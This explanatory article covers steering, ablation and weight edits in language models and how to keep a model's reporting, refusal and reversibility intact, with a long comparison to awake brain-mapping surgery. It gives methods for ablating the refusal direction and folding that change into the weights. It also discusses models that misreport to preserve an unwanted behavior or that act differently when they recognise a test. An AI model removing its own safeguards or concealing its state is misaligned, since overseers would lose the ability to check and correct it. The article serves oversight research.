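# Keeping a language model able to report, refuse and be reverted while its internals are changed

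## What can be changed inside a language model, and what must survive the change?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Two sets of numbers determine what it produces. The weights are the parameters the model learned in training, typically billions of them, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. The activations are the intermediate results that the network computes from the weights and the input, and they exist only while the model runs. People who want different behavior usually write a different prompt or train the model on more examples. Researchers can also look for the activations or weights that correspond to a concept or a habit and alter them directly. Here, *intervention* means any deliberate change to a model's activations or weights, as opposed to its prompt.

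The people responsible for a model also depend on it to report what it did and decline dangerous requests, and they need to be able to restore it if a change goes wrong. An intervention aimed at tone or an outdated fact acts on the same numbers that support those abilities, and it can damage them while the model still writes fluent text. Neurosurgeons work under a similar constraint when they remove tissue close to areas that a patient needs for speech or movement. Their methods suggest questions to ask about language models, but answering them requires experiments on language models.

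### The residual stream

Today's language models are nearly all transformers. For each token position a transformer keeps a vector, which is just a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time and often supplies stored facts. Both parts read the vector, compute something from it and add the result back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the vector after layer ℓ as

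h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ,

where h_0 is the embedding, the vector with which the token enters the model. This running total is the *residual stream*. After the last layer one more matrix, the unembedding, turns it into a score for every possible next token. The stream of GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, has 768 dimensions, according to *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026).

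The sum does not indicate where each contribution came from, so a vector that a researcher adds reaches the later layers in the same way as one that the model computed. This is why simply adding a vector can change the model's behavior.

What should one add or remove? Single neurons make poor targets, because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. Directions in the stream often do better. A common way to find one is to run the model on prompts that show some behavior and on prompts that do not, average the activations in each group, and subtract one average from the other. Another way is to train a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small auxiliary network that learns a large dictionary of directions d_1, d_2, … and rewrites each activation approximately as

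h ≈ b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + …,

with b a constant vector and almost all the coefficients f equal to zero. Each dictionary direction, an *SAE feature*, often matches a concept that a person can recognize. The dictionaries have known faults, which Barez and colleagues catalogue: some features never become active, some duplicate each other, one concept may split across several, and two training runs on the same model can yield different dictionaries. They add a caution that applies to every method. A direction that controls a behavior need not be the only place where the model represents it.

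### Steering, ablation and weight edits

*Steering* adds a chosen vector v to the stream while the model runs:

h becomes h + αv.

The multiplier α sets the strength of the steering, and a negative α pushes the model away from the concept. Researchers have used steering to make models more truthful or less sycophantic, shift their political leanings and improve their reasoning (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026, *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*). Auditors also intervene on model internals. Anthropic inhibited Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested, then observed how the model behaved in staged scenarios (*Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*).

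The formula does not specify the layer or the token positions, and methods differ widely in both. Among the five that Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) compared in *STEERINGSAFETY*, one adds its vector at a single layer and only after the user's instruction, while another acts on every token at every layer. The added vector can also be much larger than the shifts that occur without steering. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) measured how much activations naturally shift when a model moves from one task to another. In the two settings they chose, the steering vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the median natural shift, and steering at the natural scale had little effect. A steered model may therefore give the desired answer from an internal state that it would never reach without steering, which is a reason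 not to assume that its other functions behave normally there.

*Directional ablation* removes whatever part of the activation lies along one direction. For a vector r of length 1,

h becomes h − (r·h)r.

Suppose a stream has only two dimensions, r = (0.6, 0.8) represents a formal tone, and the activation is h = (2, 1). The dot product r·h is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the formal part of h is 2r = (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting it from h leaves (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of this result with r is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so nothing along r remains, and the part of h at right angles to r is unchanged.

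Researchers use ablation mainly to test whether a behavior depends on a particular direction. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports such a test on an 80-layer model whose answers sometimes derailed. Ablating the suspected direction reduced derailments from 21 to 9 of 50 items, and from 23 to 5 of 50 when the two halves of the data were swapped. Ablating a random direction as a control changed the wording of more than 40 of the 50 completions in each half, but the derailments remained, so the drop was not a generic effect of disturbing the model.

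Ablation affects more than the component along r, for two reasons. First, zero may be an unusual value for that component. If activations normally have a sizeable component along r whatever the topic, removing it produces activations unlike those the model usually processes. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) describes one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, that produced nonsense when ablated this way. Second, in most open models each sublayer rescales the vector to a standard size before using it, as *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) explains. In the example above, h had length 2.24 and the part unrelated to formality had length 1. Ablation leaves only that part, so rescaling makes it count for more than twice as much in the next computation. One direction among thousands will usually account for a smaller share of the length, so the distortion in a real model should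 be milder, but it affects the next layer's entire input.

A *weight edit* changes stored parameters and so persists after the model stops running. The simplest kind adds a rank-one matrix:

W becomes W + uvᵀ.

Here u and v are any two vectors of suitable size. For an input t, the change adds u(v·t) to the output Wt, so v determines which inputs trigger the change and how strongly, while u determines what it adds. LoRA, a popular method for fine-tuning with limited computing resources, trains a sum of a few such terms. Weight edits are best known for replacing outdated facts. Locate-and-edit methods first search for the parameters behind a fact. *Position* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the risks of such editing, notes that one of these methods, ROME, alters a single matrix in one layer.

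Edits can also change a model's style. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, strengthened a direction for brevity in the weights of five models, and mean answer length fell from 107.8 to 60.7 tokens. They had to tune the strength layer by layer because a uniform setting produced degenerate text. *Steer2Edit* (2026) translates a steering vector into edits of individual weight components.

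### Trying a lasting change in temporary form

A permanent weight edit can have exactly the same effect as ablating a direction at run time. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, and the algebra holds for any direction, not just refusal. *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering* (2024) describes the same projection for personality traits.

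Suppose the stream holds h, and some part of the model with output matrix W adds Wt to it. Ablating r afterwards gives

(h + Wt) − rrᵀ(h + Wt) = (h − rrᵀh) + (W − rrᵀW)t.

If ablation has already followed every earlier addition, h has no component along r, so rrᵀh = 0 and the first bracket is simply h. The result is h + W′t, with

W′ = W − rrᵀW.

We can therefore replace W by W′ and leave the stream alone. The same argument applies to the embedding and to every later addition to the stream. For example, let W have the columns (2, 1) and (1, 0), and let t = (1, 1). Then Wt = (3, 1), and ablating r = (0.6, 0.8) from it gives (1.44, −1.08). Removing r from each column of W instead gives (0.8, −0.6) and (0.64, −0.48), which add up to the same vector. Replacing W by W′ is also a rank-one edit in the sense above, with u = −r and v = Wᵀr.

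The equivalence is exact only if the edit covers everything that writes to the stream: the token embedding, the positional embedding if the model has one, the output matrices of attention and MLP, and any output biases. In a mixture-of-experts model, where each layer contains many alternative MLPs, the edit must cover every expert, and *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) does this for GPT-OSS-20B. The run-time version must also act after every addition to the stream, at all layers and token positions. Ablation at only one layer is a weaker intervention because later layers can write the component back.

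Partial suppression needs more care because changing the weights and changing the stream at run time can give different results. Suppose two layers each add 4 units along r, and the aim is to halve the total. Halving each layer's contribution in the weights leaves 2 + 2 = 4. A run-time rule that halves the stream's whole component along r after each addition leaves 2 after the first layer and (2 + 4)/2 = 3 after the second. The two methods agree only if the run-time rule halves each layer's contribution before adding it to the stream.

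Architecture can also break the match. Gemma 2 normalizes each sublayer's output before adding it to the residual stream. This multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor, which can give a projected output a component along r again. The normalization layer can't perform the projection itself because it scales each coordinate separately. *WAQS* (Zhu and Khalili, 2026) could fold an intervention into that layer only by restricting the matrix to its diagonal. DeepSeek's V4-Pro and V4-Flash differ even more, with four parallel residual streams, as Raschka describes. Most interpretability techniques assume a single stream, and *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) warns that they do not transfer directly.

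Steering can also be made to last by storing the steering vector in a layer's bias, a fixed vector that the layer adds to its output. A matrix alone cannot hold the steering vector, because a matrix's output depends on the input and the steering vector is constant. Zhu and Khalili state that, in general, a linear layer can absorb an intervention exactly when the intervention is affine, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant. Steering that switches on only when some threshold is crossed is not affine, so it has to be applied at run time.

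A team worried about side effects can first install the ablation as a temporary hook in the software that runs the model, test reporting and refusal with the hook in place, and write the change into the weights only if the results are good. If the results are bad, the team removes the hook, and the stored model is unchanged. The results apply to the permanent edit only as far as the conditions above hold, and only until someone trains the model again. Further training can change the edited weights, whereas a hook would keep removing the direction throughout that training.

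### The oversight channel

Ordinary capability tests are a poor guide to whether an intervention has damaged something a model's overseers need. When Siu and colleagues steered three small models on harmfulness, hallucination or bias, reasoning scores changed by less than 2%. Social behaviors, such as flattering the user, and moral and political judgments changed most, by over 10% in one model.

A change to a language model's internals must preserve, at a minimum, the *oversight channel*, the functions through which people check and correct the model. These are the model's ability to report, its ability to refuse, and people's ability to revert it.

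A model **reports** when its output gives people accurate information about the model's own state and conduct, including whether it is holding something back. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that would have prevented this for some users. Anthropic wrote in the system card that it would limit the model's effectiveness on requests about building frontier language models, using altered prompts, steering vectors or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, and that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that a user could receive a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

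The argument for secrecy was that a visible downgrade shows an evader exactly which requests trigger the safeguard. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the card, grants this point but concludes that hidden changes were still the worse choice, because they give every user grounds to suspect every odd answer. Anthropic reversed the policy within 48 hours. Under its revised card, the user of an app sees that another model has taken over, and a developer receives a stated reason for the refusal. The surrounding software delivers both notices. Whether a steered model could itself report that something was off depends on internal representations such as the J-space, the small set that a model is poised to put into words.

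A model **refuses** when it declines a harmful request. The most direct way to remove this behavior is to ablate the direction that carries it. When Glass and colleagues projected that direction out of the weights, fully in some models and partly in others, the mean refusal rate on harmful prompts dropped from 90% to 6%. Li and colleagues found that steering toward an unrelated trait can also weaken refusal unintentionally. Searching for apologetic phrases is not enough to measure refusal. Arditi and colleagues show one answer that opens by declining but then supplies the harmful material, and another that never declines but harmlessly corrects the user's false premise, so they scored refusal and harmfulness separately.

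For both refusal and reporting, it matters whether the model has lost an ability or only the disposition to use it. A model that complies with a harmful request may no longer represent the request as harmful, so that it cannot refuse on that ground, or it may still represent the harm and be able to refuse. Similarly, if a model is silent about tests after auditors suppress its recognition of them, it could have stopped recognizing tests or only stopped mentioning them. A single failed answer doesn't distinguish these cases, and Barez and colleagues point out that behavioral tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent.

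Anthropic ran some of its biological and chemical risk tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the usual harmlessness safeguards, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. Even that version sometimes considered refusing.

Glass and colleagues give more direct evidence of what survives. They took the models whose refusal they had suppressed and fine-tuned them on a general instruction dataset, where they estimated that about one example in a thousand was a refusal. The mean refusal rate rose from 6% back to 61%, but it was only 7% after reinforcement learning on different data. Such a large recovery from so few refusal examples is consistent with the explanation the researchers had thought likely, that the ability survived and training opened another route to it. Training could also have created part of the behavior anew.

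Finally, people can **revert** a model when they can restore it to its earlier state, which depends partly on the model and partly on what they saved. Removing a run-time hook ends steering. Anyone who kept u and v can subtract an added term uvᵀ. Projection, however, destroys information. In the two-dimensional example, (2, 1) and (1.4, 0.2) both become (0.8, −0.6), so the starting point can't be recovered from the result alone. Undoing the projection therefore requires a stored copy of the original matrix W, or at least of the row rᵀW that the projection deleted from it.

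Reversibility is therefore lost simply when the edited file replaces the original and no record survives. Youssef and colleagues describe conditions that make this easy. Anyone can upload a modified model to a public platform and claim it is improved, and nobody verifies what changed. ROME-style edits change a tiny fraction of the model's parameters and don't affect its running speed, so a person who downloads it has little reason to suspect an edit and, without the original file, nothing to compare it with.

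Testing a model's behavior is no substitute for that comparison. In Glass and colleagues' models that had begun to refuse again, fine-tuning had undone only 0.4% of the weight edit on average. An overseer who tested only refusal could have wrongly concluded that the original model had been restored.

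## How do neurosurgeons protect speech and movement while they operate?

Surgeons cannot put back brain tissue they have removed, so they have to test what it does before they cut. The methods described here come mostly from operations on gliomas, tumors that grow into the surrounding brain without a clear edge. Patients generally live longer when surgeons remove more of the tumor. But the tissue in and around it may be *eloquent cortex*, whose loss would cause a noticeable deficit, such as loss of speech or movement, and such a deficit can cancel the gain in survival. *Intraoperative functional brain mapping for glioma surgery* (Chen, Bergsneider and colleagues, 2026) describes the protocol at the University of California San Francisco (UCSF). It cites a study of glioblastoma, an aggressive glioma, in which median survival was 19 months after a complete removal without deficits. Patients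 who had a deficit after a complete removal died sooner, about as soon as patients whose removal was incomplete.

Scans before surgery give only a rough map. People differ in where their language areas lie, a tumor can displace them, and the brain shifts once the skull is open. According to Chen and colleagues, magnetoencephalography, which locates brain activity from its magnetic field, is typically off by about 12 to 19 mm. Functional MRI has located language cortex correctly in as few as 43% of patients. Surgeons therefore use *stimulation mapping*, in which they pass a small current into a site in the brain while the patient performs a task and see whether the task fails. The current disturbs the tissue for a few seconds, so surgeons can estimate what removing it would do. Language tests need a patient who can speak, so surgeons do them during an *awake craniotomy*, in which the patient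 is conscious for at least the middle part of the operation.

### Preparing the tests and the patient

Before surgery, the patient names objects, reads single words and makes up sentences. The UCSF team discards any item that gives the patient trouble, so a later failure on a remaining item probably comes from the electrical current or the cutting. If the patient makes errors on more than 35% of the objects, doctors use drugs to reduce the brain swelling for two or three days, then test again. Patients who do not improve are usually poor candidates for mapping because new errors would be hard to tell from old ones.

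Picture naming is the standard task, and surgeons add reading, repetition or grammar where the nearby tissue is likely to support them. When naming pictures, saying "fork" for "spoon" points to different pathways than garbling the sounds of "spoon". When an error does not fit the region under the probe, the UCSF team checks the location again and looks for a hidden seizure. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The clinical and neurocognitive functional changes with awake brain mapping for gliomas*, had patients say the Chinese for "this is a …" before naming each picture. A patient who can say the phrase but not the name has trouble finding the word, while one who can say neither has lost speech more generally, possibly because of a seizure.

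Mapping protects only the abilities that the tasks test. Al-Adli, Young and colleagues point out in *Technical Aspects of Motor and Language Mapping in Glioma Patients* (2023) that patients may still develop cognitive problems that affect their ability to return to work. Tests of attention and self-control exist, but UCSF does not use them routinely because they take time and can tire an awake patient.

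At UCSF, anesthetists keep the patient asleep or sedated while the surgeons open the skull, then wake the patient for testing and resume sedation for the closing. They stop the main sedatives at least 15 minutes before the tests, because a drowsy patient makes mistakes that the current didn't cause. If the surgeons need to map both movement and language, they start with movement, which is easier to observe in someone still waking up. Al-Adli and colleagues report failure rates of up to 6.4% for awake operations and link the failures to poor patient selection and drug side effects.

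### Stimulating one site at a time

The UCSF surgeon picks test sites about 1 cm apart and touches each with a probe whose two tips are 5 mm apart. The current starts at 2 milliamperes (mA) and lasts three to four seconds while the patient performs the task. The surgeon raises the current until the patient fails the task, the brain shows abnormal electrical activity, or the current reaches 4 mA. The surgeon tests each site at least three times, never twice in a row. If the patient makes errors on at least two of three trials, the site counts as positive and the surgeon marks it with a numbered tag.

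Other hospitals use similar rules with different settings. Wang and colleagues began at 1 mA and went up to 8 mA if necessary. *Intraoperative electrocorticography–guided glioma surgery* (2026) describes currents of 1 to 5 mA with the same requirement of two responses in three trials.

The repetition matters because patients also make mistakes when no current is flowing. In *Causal parametric language mapping with electrical stimulation during awake neurosurgery*, Belkhir, Garcea and colleagues (2026) found that patients made errors on 7.7% of pictures shown without stimulation. If a single error were enough, a harmless site would have a 7.7% chance of looking positive on any one trial. The chance of two or more such errors in three trials is about 1.7%, assuming the errors are independent. Wang and colleagues also showed at least one picture without stimulation between any two stimulated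 ones, and in *Supratentorial Gliomas in Eloquent Areas* (2013) the patient did not know when the current was on. Both practices help separate the effect of the current from fatigue or expectation.

The current a surgeon applies spreads through nearby tissue and along white matter, the bundles of fibers that connect distant regions, so a patient can fail a task because the current affected a region other than the one being tested. Current can also set off after-discharges, bursts of abnormal activity that outlast the stimulation and may grow into a seizure. *Mapping of the Language Cortex* (2021) therefore counts a language failure as positive only if no after-discharge accompanies it. In *Static Visual Agnosia Following Awake Resection of a Left Frontal Low-Grade Glioma* (2025), the surgeons responded to an after-discharge by stopping stimulation, rinsing the cortex with cold fluid, and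 resuming at a lower current. Chen and colleagues put the rate of focal seizures during surgery at 3.4% to 12.6%, while Al-Adli and colleagues report a range of 2.5% to 54% across awake operations. Surgeons therefore have to compromise on the current, since a weak one may miss an important site and a strong one may make nearby sites seem important too.

A site is negative if the patient keeps performing correctly up to the maximum current. UCSF surgeons treat such tissue as safe to cut. They expose little more than the tumor, and if they find no positive site there, they do not enlarge the opening to look for one. Al-Adli and colleagues, also at UCSF, write that this method very rarely misses a language site. The method comes in part from a 2008 series of language-mapping operations by Sanai, Mirzadeh and Berger. Berger is also an author of both later UCSF papers, so the claim about the method's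 reliability comes from the group that developed it.

A negative map can also mean that the task was wrong or the test did not work. *Feasibility of intraoperative neuromonitoring and cortical/subcortical mapping in patients with cerebral lesions* (2023) reports that 0.7% of procedures gave only negative results or no usable motor or sensory signal. It concludes that the tumors in those cases were not in functional tissue, but a faulty recording would have produced the same results.

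### Cutting while the patient keeps talking

The surgeon enters through tissue where stimulation did not affect speech or movement, and leaves a margin of 5 to 10 mm around every surface site where it did. Below the surface, in the white matter tracts, the surgeon alternates between cutting and stimulating. Wang and colleagues kept their patients counting, naming and reading throughout the removal. Chen and colleagues say that most lasting deficits that appear during surgery come from the deep part of the operation.

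Surgeons have no common rule for when to stop removing tissue. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Neurological outcomes and survival in patients with intracranial lesions undergoing awake craniotomy*, stopped when consecutive stimulations gave positive responses within 5 mm of the edge of the resection. In *Motor Deficits After Insular Glioma Surgery* (2026), surgeons stopped when the patient's language faltered. Al-Adli and colleagues note that permanent deficits tend to follow when surgeons keep removing tissue before a deficit has recovered.

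Surgeons can also stop too soon. Removing tissue from the supplementary motor area, which helps plan movements, often causes deficits that largely resolve later. UCSF surgeons found that keeping patients awake for testing during these operations could lead the surgeons to stop early without preventing the deficits, and they now operate on this area with the patient asleep.

### Monitoring movement under anesthesia

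Surgeons can test the motor pathways of a sleeping patient with *motor evoked potentials*. An electrode on the scalp or motor cortex delivers a short series of pulses, and other electrodes record the response in the muscles. The team can repeat the measurement every 30 seconds.

At UCSF, an alarm goes off if the response irreversibly shrinks by more than 50% or the current needed to produce it rises by more than 20%. If the patient's threshold was 100 mA at the start, the second condition is met above 120 mA. Al-Adli and colleagues stress that the field has no agreed criteria. The signal sometimes drops in patients who turn out to have no weakness and stays normal in some who do.

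After an alarm, the team therefore pauses to look for the cause. They check the anesthetic, the patient's temperature and blood pressure, and whether the brain has sagged away from the electrodes. The surgeons may fill the cavity with fluid to bring the brain back into position, loosen the instruments that hold tissue aside, or treat a blood vessel in spasm.

The team uses these recordings to check whether the pathway still works. The surgeon estimates how far away it is by stimulating the wall of the cavity with a single-tipped probe at high frequency. As a rule of thumb, each milliampere needed to make a muscle respond corresponds to a millimeter of distance, so a response at 2 to 5 mA means that motor fibers are roughly 2 to 5 mm away, and the surgeon begins to limit the removal. UCSF surgeons repeat the test after every 2 or 3 mm of cutting. An older low-frequency technique had located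 the descending motor fibers in only 43% of 702 operations, so the lack of a response with that technique was weak evidence that the tissue was safe to cut.

### What correct answers can hide

Standard mapping sorts trials into failures and successes. Belkhir and colleagues tested whether the successes also contain information, using 2,236 naming trials from 19 patients, 867 with stimulation and 1,369 without. The error rate rose from 7.7% without stimulation to 14.1% with it. Even when patients named the picture correctly, they took longer on average during stimulation, and higher currents slowed them more.

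Correct answers came more slowly when the stimulated site was close to a place where stimulation had caused errors, or when white matter connected the two strongly. Within individual patients, the strength of the connection predicted the delay better than physical distance did. Stimulation of regions that retrieve a word's meaning delayed the answer most when it came early, and stimulation of regions that control speech movements delayed it most when it came late. So a site can affect naming even though the patient passes every trial. Belkhir and colleagues suggest that counting errors alone may underestimate what some regions contribute. They cite an earlier study in which 129 of 186 patients had no positive naming site in the exposed part of the temporal lobe, a region with well-known language functions.

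One of their results is harder to interpret. For every extra 100 milliseconds of stimulation, correct answers came 38 milliseconds later on average, and in some speech regions the delay approached the full 100. The surgeons set the duration for clinical reasons rather than at random. If they sometimes held the probe in place until the patient answered, slow answers would have caused longer stimulation, not the reverse. The comparison between pictures shown with and without stimulation does not have this problem. The study measured performance during surgery and did not test whether patients fare better when surgeons also spare sites where stimulation only slows answers. At least one author is affiliated with a company, MindTrace Technologies.

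### Why surgeons test patients instead of asking them

Surgeons ask patients about bodily sensations, such as a tingling finger, because nobody else can observe them. In *Targeting grasp-related cortical areas for intracortical brain-machine interfaces* (2026), a participant described which parts of his hand he felt after each stimulation, and the surgeon used his answers to decide where to implant electrodes. To find speech areas in the same operation, the team had him count and recite the alphabet and watched for interruptions.

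Self-report is a poor way to test language during surgery because the patient needs language to give the report, so a current that stops speech also stops the patient from saying so. The question "Do you feel all right?" also has no correct answer that the team can compare with a baseline, whereas a request to name a picture of a comb does.

Some people are also unaware of what they have lost, a condition neurologists call *anosognosia*. After a stroke, some patients with a paralyzed arm insist they can move it. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but use wrong or invented words, and often do not notice that listeners cannot follow them. These cases show that a sincere report of normal function can be false, but they involve lasting damage and do not establish how often a patient in the operating room overlooks a brief error. The delays that Belkhir and colleagues measured are a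 milder case. The answers sounded normal to the clinicians too, and only the recorded times revealed an effect.

Once a patient has failed a task, it becomes useful to ask them why. *Dynamic Causal Tractography Analysis of Auditory Descriptive Naming* describes bedside mapping in which patients answered spoken questions during stimulation. When a patient could not answer, the clinicians asked for the reason, and a neuropsychologist used the explanation to identify which part of language processing had failed.

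### How patients fare

Nearly all the evidence that mapping helps patients is observational. Surgeons chose which patients to map, so the groups may have differed from the start. The 2008 series by Sanai and co-authors came from a single center. A 2012 meta-analysis by De Witt Hamer and colleagues, described in *Novel intraoperative strategies for enhancing tumor control*, covered 90 studies and 8,091 patients. It found fewer late severe deficits and more extensive removals with mapping, even though the mapped tumors were more often in functional regions.

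*Impact of intraoperative stimulation mapping on high-grade glioma surgery outcome* (Gerritsen, Arends and colleagues, 2018) combined 53 observational studies of 9,102 patients with fast-growing tumors. Median survival was 16.87 months after awake surgery and 12.04 months after surgery under general anesthesia. Complications affected 13% of patients who had mapping, whether awake or asleep, and 21% of those who did not. The survival figure for awake surgery comes from only three studies with 210 patients, and the analysis compared them with patients from other studies. The survival advantage was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included patients who had mapping under anesthesia.

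A newer meta-analysis by Nowacka, Śniegocki and colleagues (2026), *Awake Craniotomy Versus General Anesthesia for Resection of High-Grade Gliomas*, included only studies that compared the two approaches directly. It covered 11 studies and 2,689 patients. Three months after surgery, 13% of patients who had been awake had neurological deficits, compared with 21% of those under general anesthesia. These percentages are close to the plain averages of two studies with very different rates, 3.3% and 8.6% in one and 22% and 33% in the other, but deficits were less common after awake surgery in both.

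Their survival estimate is less reliable. They report a hazard ratio of 0.70, meaning that patients in the awake group died at a 30% lower rate. For three of the four studies behind this number, they estimated the hazard ratio by squaring the ratio of the median survival times. If the death rate is constant over time, as their method assumes, the hazard ratio equals the ratio of the medians, and squaring it exaggerates the difference. In one study the medians were 13.2 and 15.4 months, which gives a hazard ratio of 0.86, but they used 0.74. They took only the fourth hazard ratio, 0.68, directly from a study, which followed a matched cohort of 536 patients.

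The only randomized trial, published in 2007 with 53 patients, did not favor awake surgery. Median survival was 6 months in the awake group and 7 months under anesthesia, a difference that was not significant. Nowacka and colleagues suggest that the trial predates modern techniques and included tumors in all locations, although its title refers to lesions of eloquent cortex. They also warn that awake surgery requires a cooperative patient, so the awake groups in the other studies may have been healthier to begin with.

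*Beyond the cortex, early deficits, late recovery* (Nassor, Mousazadeh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed language outcomes in ten studies of 532 awake-surgery patients. The share with early deficits ranged from 2.2% to 100%, partly because some teams tested immediately after surgery and others waited up to a week. At three months or later, three studies that reported on whole cohorts found language deficits in 0% to 5.6% of patients, where 5.6% was one patient out of 18. Nassor and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as very low, and individual hospitals have reported worse results. In Wang and colleagues' series of 80 patients, 15% still had a motor or language deficit after three months.

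The result also depends on what the follow-up tests measure. In one study in the review, patients with tumors in the left frontal or temporal lobe took detailed language tests. Of those who had lost part of the uncinate fasciculus, a tract that connects these lobes, 8 of 17 scored below the normal range at naming famous faces three months later, compared with 2 of 20 whose tract was intact. A general test for aphasia could easily miss difficulty with people's names.

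### Comparing the operation with a change to a model

Most steps of an awake operation have a plausible counterpart when researchers change a language model. The analogy in the table is not evidence that the same steps work on models.

| Step in surgery | Possible counterpart in a model |
|---|---|
| Testing the patient beforehand | Record how the unmodified model reports and refuses on a fixed set of prompts, and note which ones it already fails |
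| Choosing tasks to suit the region | Test abilities that the intervention might affect, as well as the behavior it targets |
| Stimulating a site briefly | Apply the change through a removable hook before writing it into the weights |
| Repeating trials and mixing in unstimulated pictures | Repeat each prompt and include *sham runs*, identical test runs in which the researchers alter nothing |
| Tagging positive sites | List the directions and layers where a change disrupts reporting or refusal, and avoid them |
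| Cutting in small steps during the tasks | Raise the *dose*, the strength of the intervention, gradually and test the model at each level |
| Stopping at an alarm | Decide in advance how large a decline will halt the intervention |

Waking the patient has no real counterpart, because a model is ready for testing as soon as it runs. The other differences matter more.

A team can copy a model, change the copy and keep the original. It can run thousands of tests in parallel and try changes it expects to be destructive. A surgeon has only one brain to work on, and the patient tires, so three trials per site have to suffice and some abilities go untested. Researchers who work on a copy have much less reason to leave such gaps. For instance, they could test every direction in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, though they could never test every possible prompt.

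Most early language deficits in Nassor and colleagues' review resolved by around three months, possibly because swelling and temporary disturbances of brain networks subsided. A surgeon may accept a deficit that usually passes, but a deficit in an edited model remains until somebody repairs it through further training or restores the saved original.

A margin of 5 to 10 mm protects a patient because function occupies tissue in a particular place. Directions in a model's residual stream have no physical separation, so distance doesn't mean the same thing there. The finding that connections predicted delays better than distance did may be a closer parallel, but researchers would have to establish separately which parts of a model a given change affects.

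Finally, a patient normally shares the surgeon's aim of preserving speech and has little to gain by hiding a difficulty, but a model may have reasons to misreport. If training has given it a preference for a behavior that its overseers want to remove, a false report could help that behavior survive. A model that recognizes a test may also answer differently than in ordinary use. Overseers therefore have to consider both concealment and the possibility, as in anosognosia, that the model cannot detect what has changed.

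## Which parts of a model carry its ability to report?

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which studies a language model's reports in a way that resembles stimulation mapping. They looked for the internal representations that a model is ready to put into words, then swapped or removed them to see which abilities changed. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

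The title refers to global workspace theory, an account of human consciousness. According to the theory, most of the brain's specialized processes run separately and unconsciously, and information becomes conscious when a small shared channel broadcasts it to many of them. For oversight, the comparison with consciousness matters less than the finding that the model's reports depend on a small part of its activity, and that an intervention can damage that part while the text still looks normal.

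### Finding what a model is poised to say

The researchers call their method the Jacobian lens, or *J-lens*. It starts from the residual stream h_ℓ at some middle layer ℓ. A small change to h_ℓ passes through the later layers and alters the final stream, both at the same token position and at later ones. For small changes the relation is nearly linear, so a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, describes it. Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix:

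J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t].

Here t is the position where the change begins and t′ is any position from t onward. E stands for the average over all such pairs of positions in 1,000 passages of ordinary text. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by J_ℓ and then apply the model's own last step, the unembedding W_U:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

The norm rescales the vector as the model usually would, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of tokens that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later.

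Averaging the derivative over prompts separates what a model could say from what it is about to say. In a single prompt, the derivative reflects both the model's general tendency to put a concept into words and how that prompt uses the concept. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one direction represents "spider". In a question about legs, strengthening it raises the score of "eight" by 4 and the score of "spider" by 2. In three other passages, it doesn't affect "eight" but raises "spider" by 1, 3 and 2. "Eight" rises more in the first passage, but averaged over all four, "spider" rises by 2 and "eight" by only 1.

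The lens therefore predicts the next token poorly. Through most of the network it does worse than the logit lens, an older method that applies the unembedding directly to a middle layer. Gurnee and colleagues consider this an advantage because they want the intermediate content. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a painting while following an instruction to work out 3² − 2. The lens gave "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, although neither word appeared in the output.

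Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction, a *J-lens vector*. These vectors outnumber the stream's dimensions and together span it, so any activation is some combination of them. The researchers therefore define the *J-space* more narrowly, as the set of points that are sums of positive multiples of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. An activation's J-space component is the nearest such point. This component accounts for at most about 10% of the variance in activations. It carries meaningful content only from about 38% of the way through the layers, and in the last 8% or so it mostly reflects the next token.

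This definition makes the J-space awkward to remove or shield, because the J-lens vectors span the stream and ablating all of their directions would erase the whole stream.

### Swapping the contents of a report

In the simplest test, researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, "Soccer" was prominent in the lens. The researchers measured how much of the activation lay along the vectors for "Soccer" and "Rugby", swapped the two amounts, and left the part orthogonal to both vectors unchanged. The model then said it had thought of rugby.

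Part of this result follows from the method, which selects directions because they make the model say a word. A more demanding test used concept vectors that the researchers found without the lens. They recorded activations just before the model answered a request to "Tell me about" a concept, subtracted the average for 100 other concepts, and split the result into a J-space component and a remainder. The J-space component held a median of 6–7% of the concept vector's variance, but swapping that component alone put the target word in the top five outputs on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. Swapping pure J-lens vectors did so on 88% of trials.

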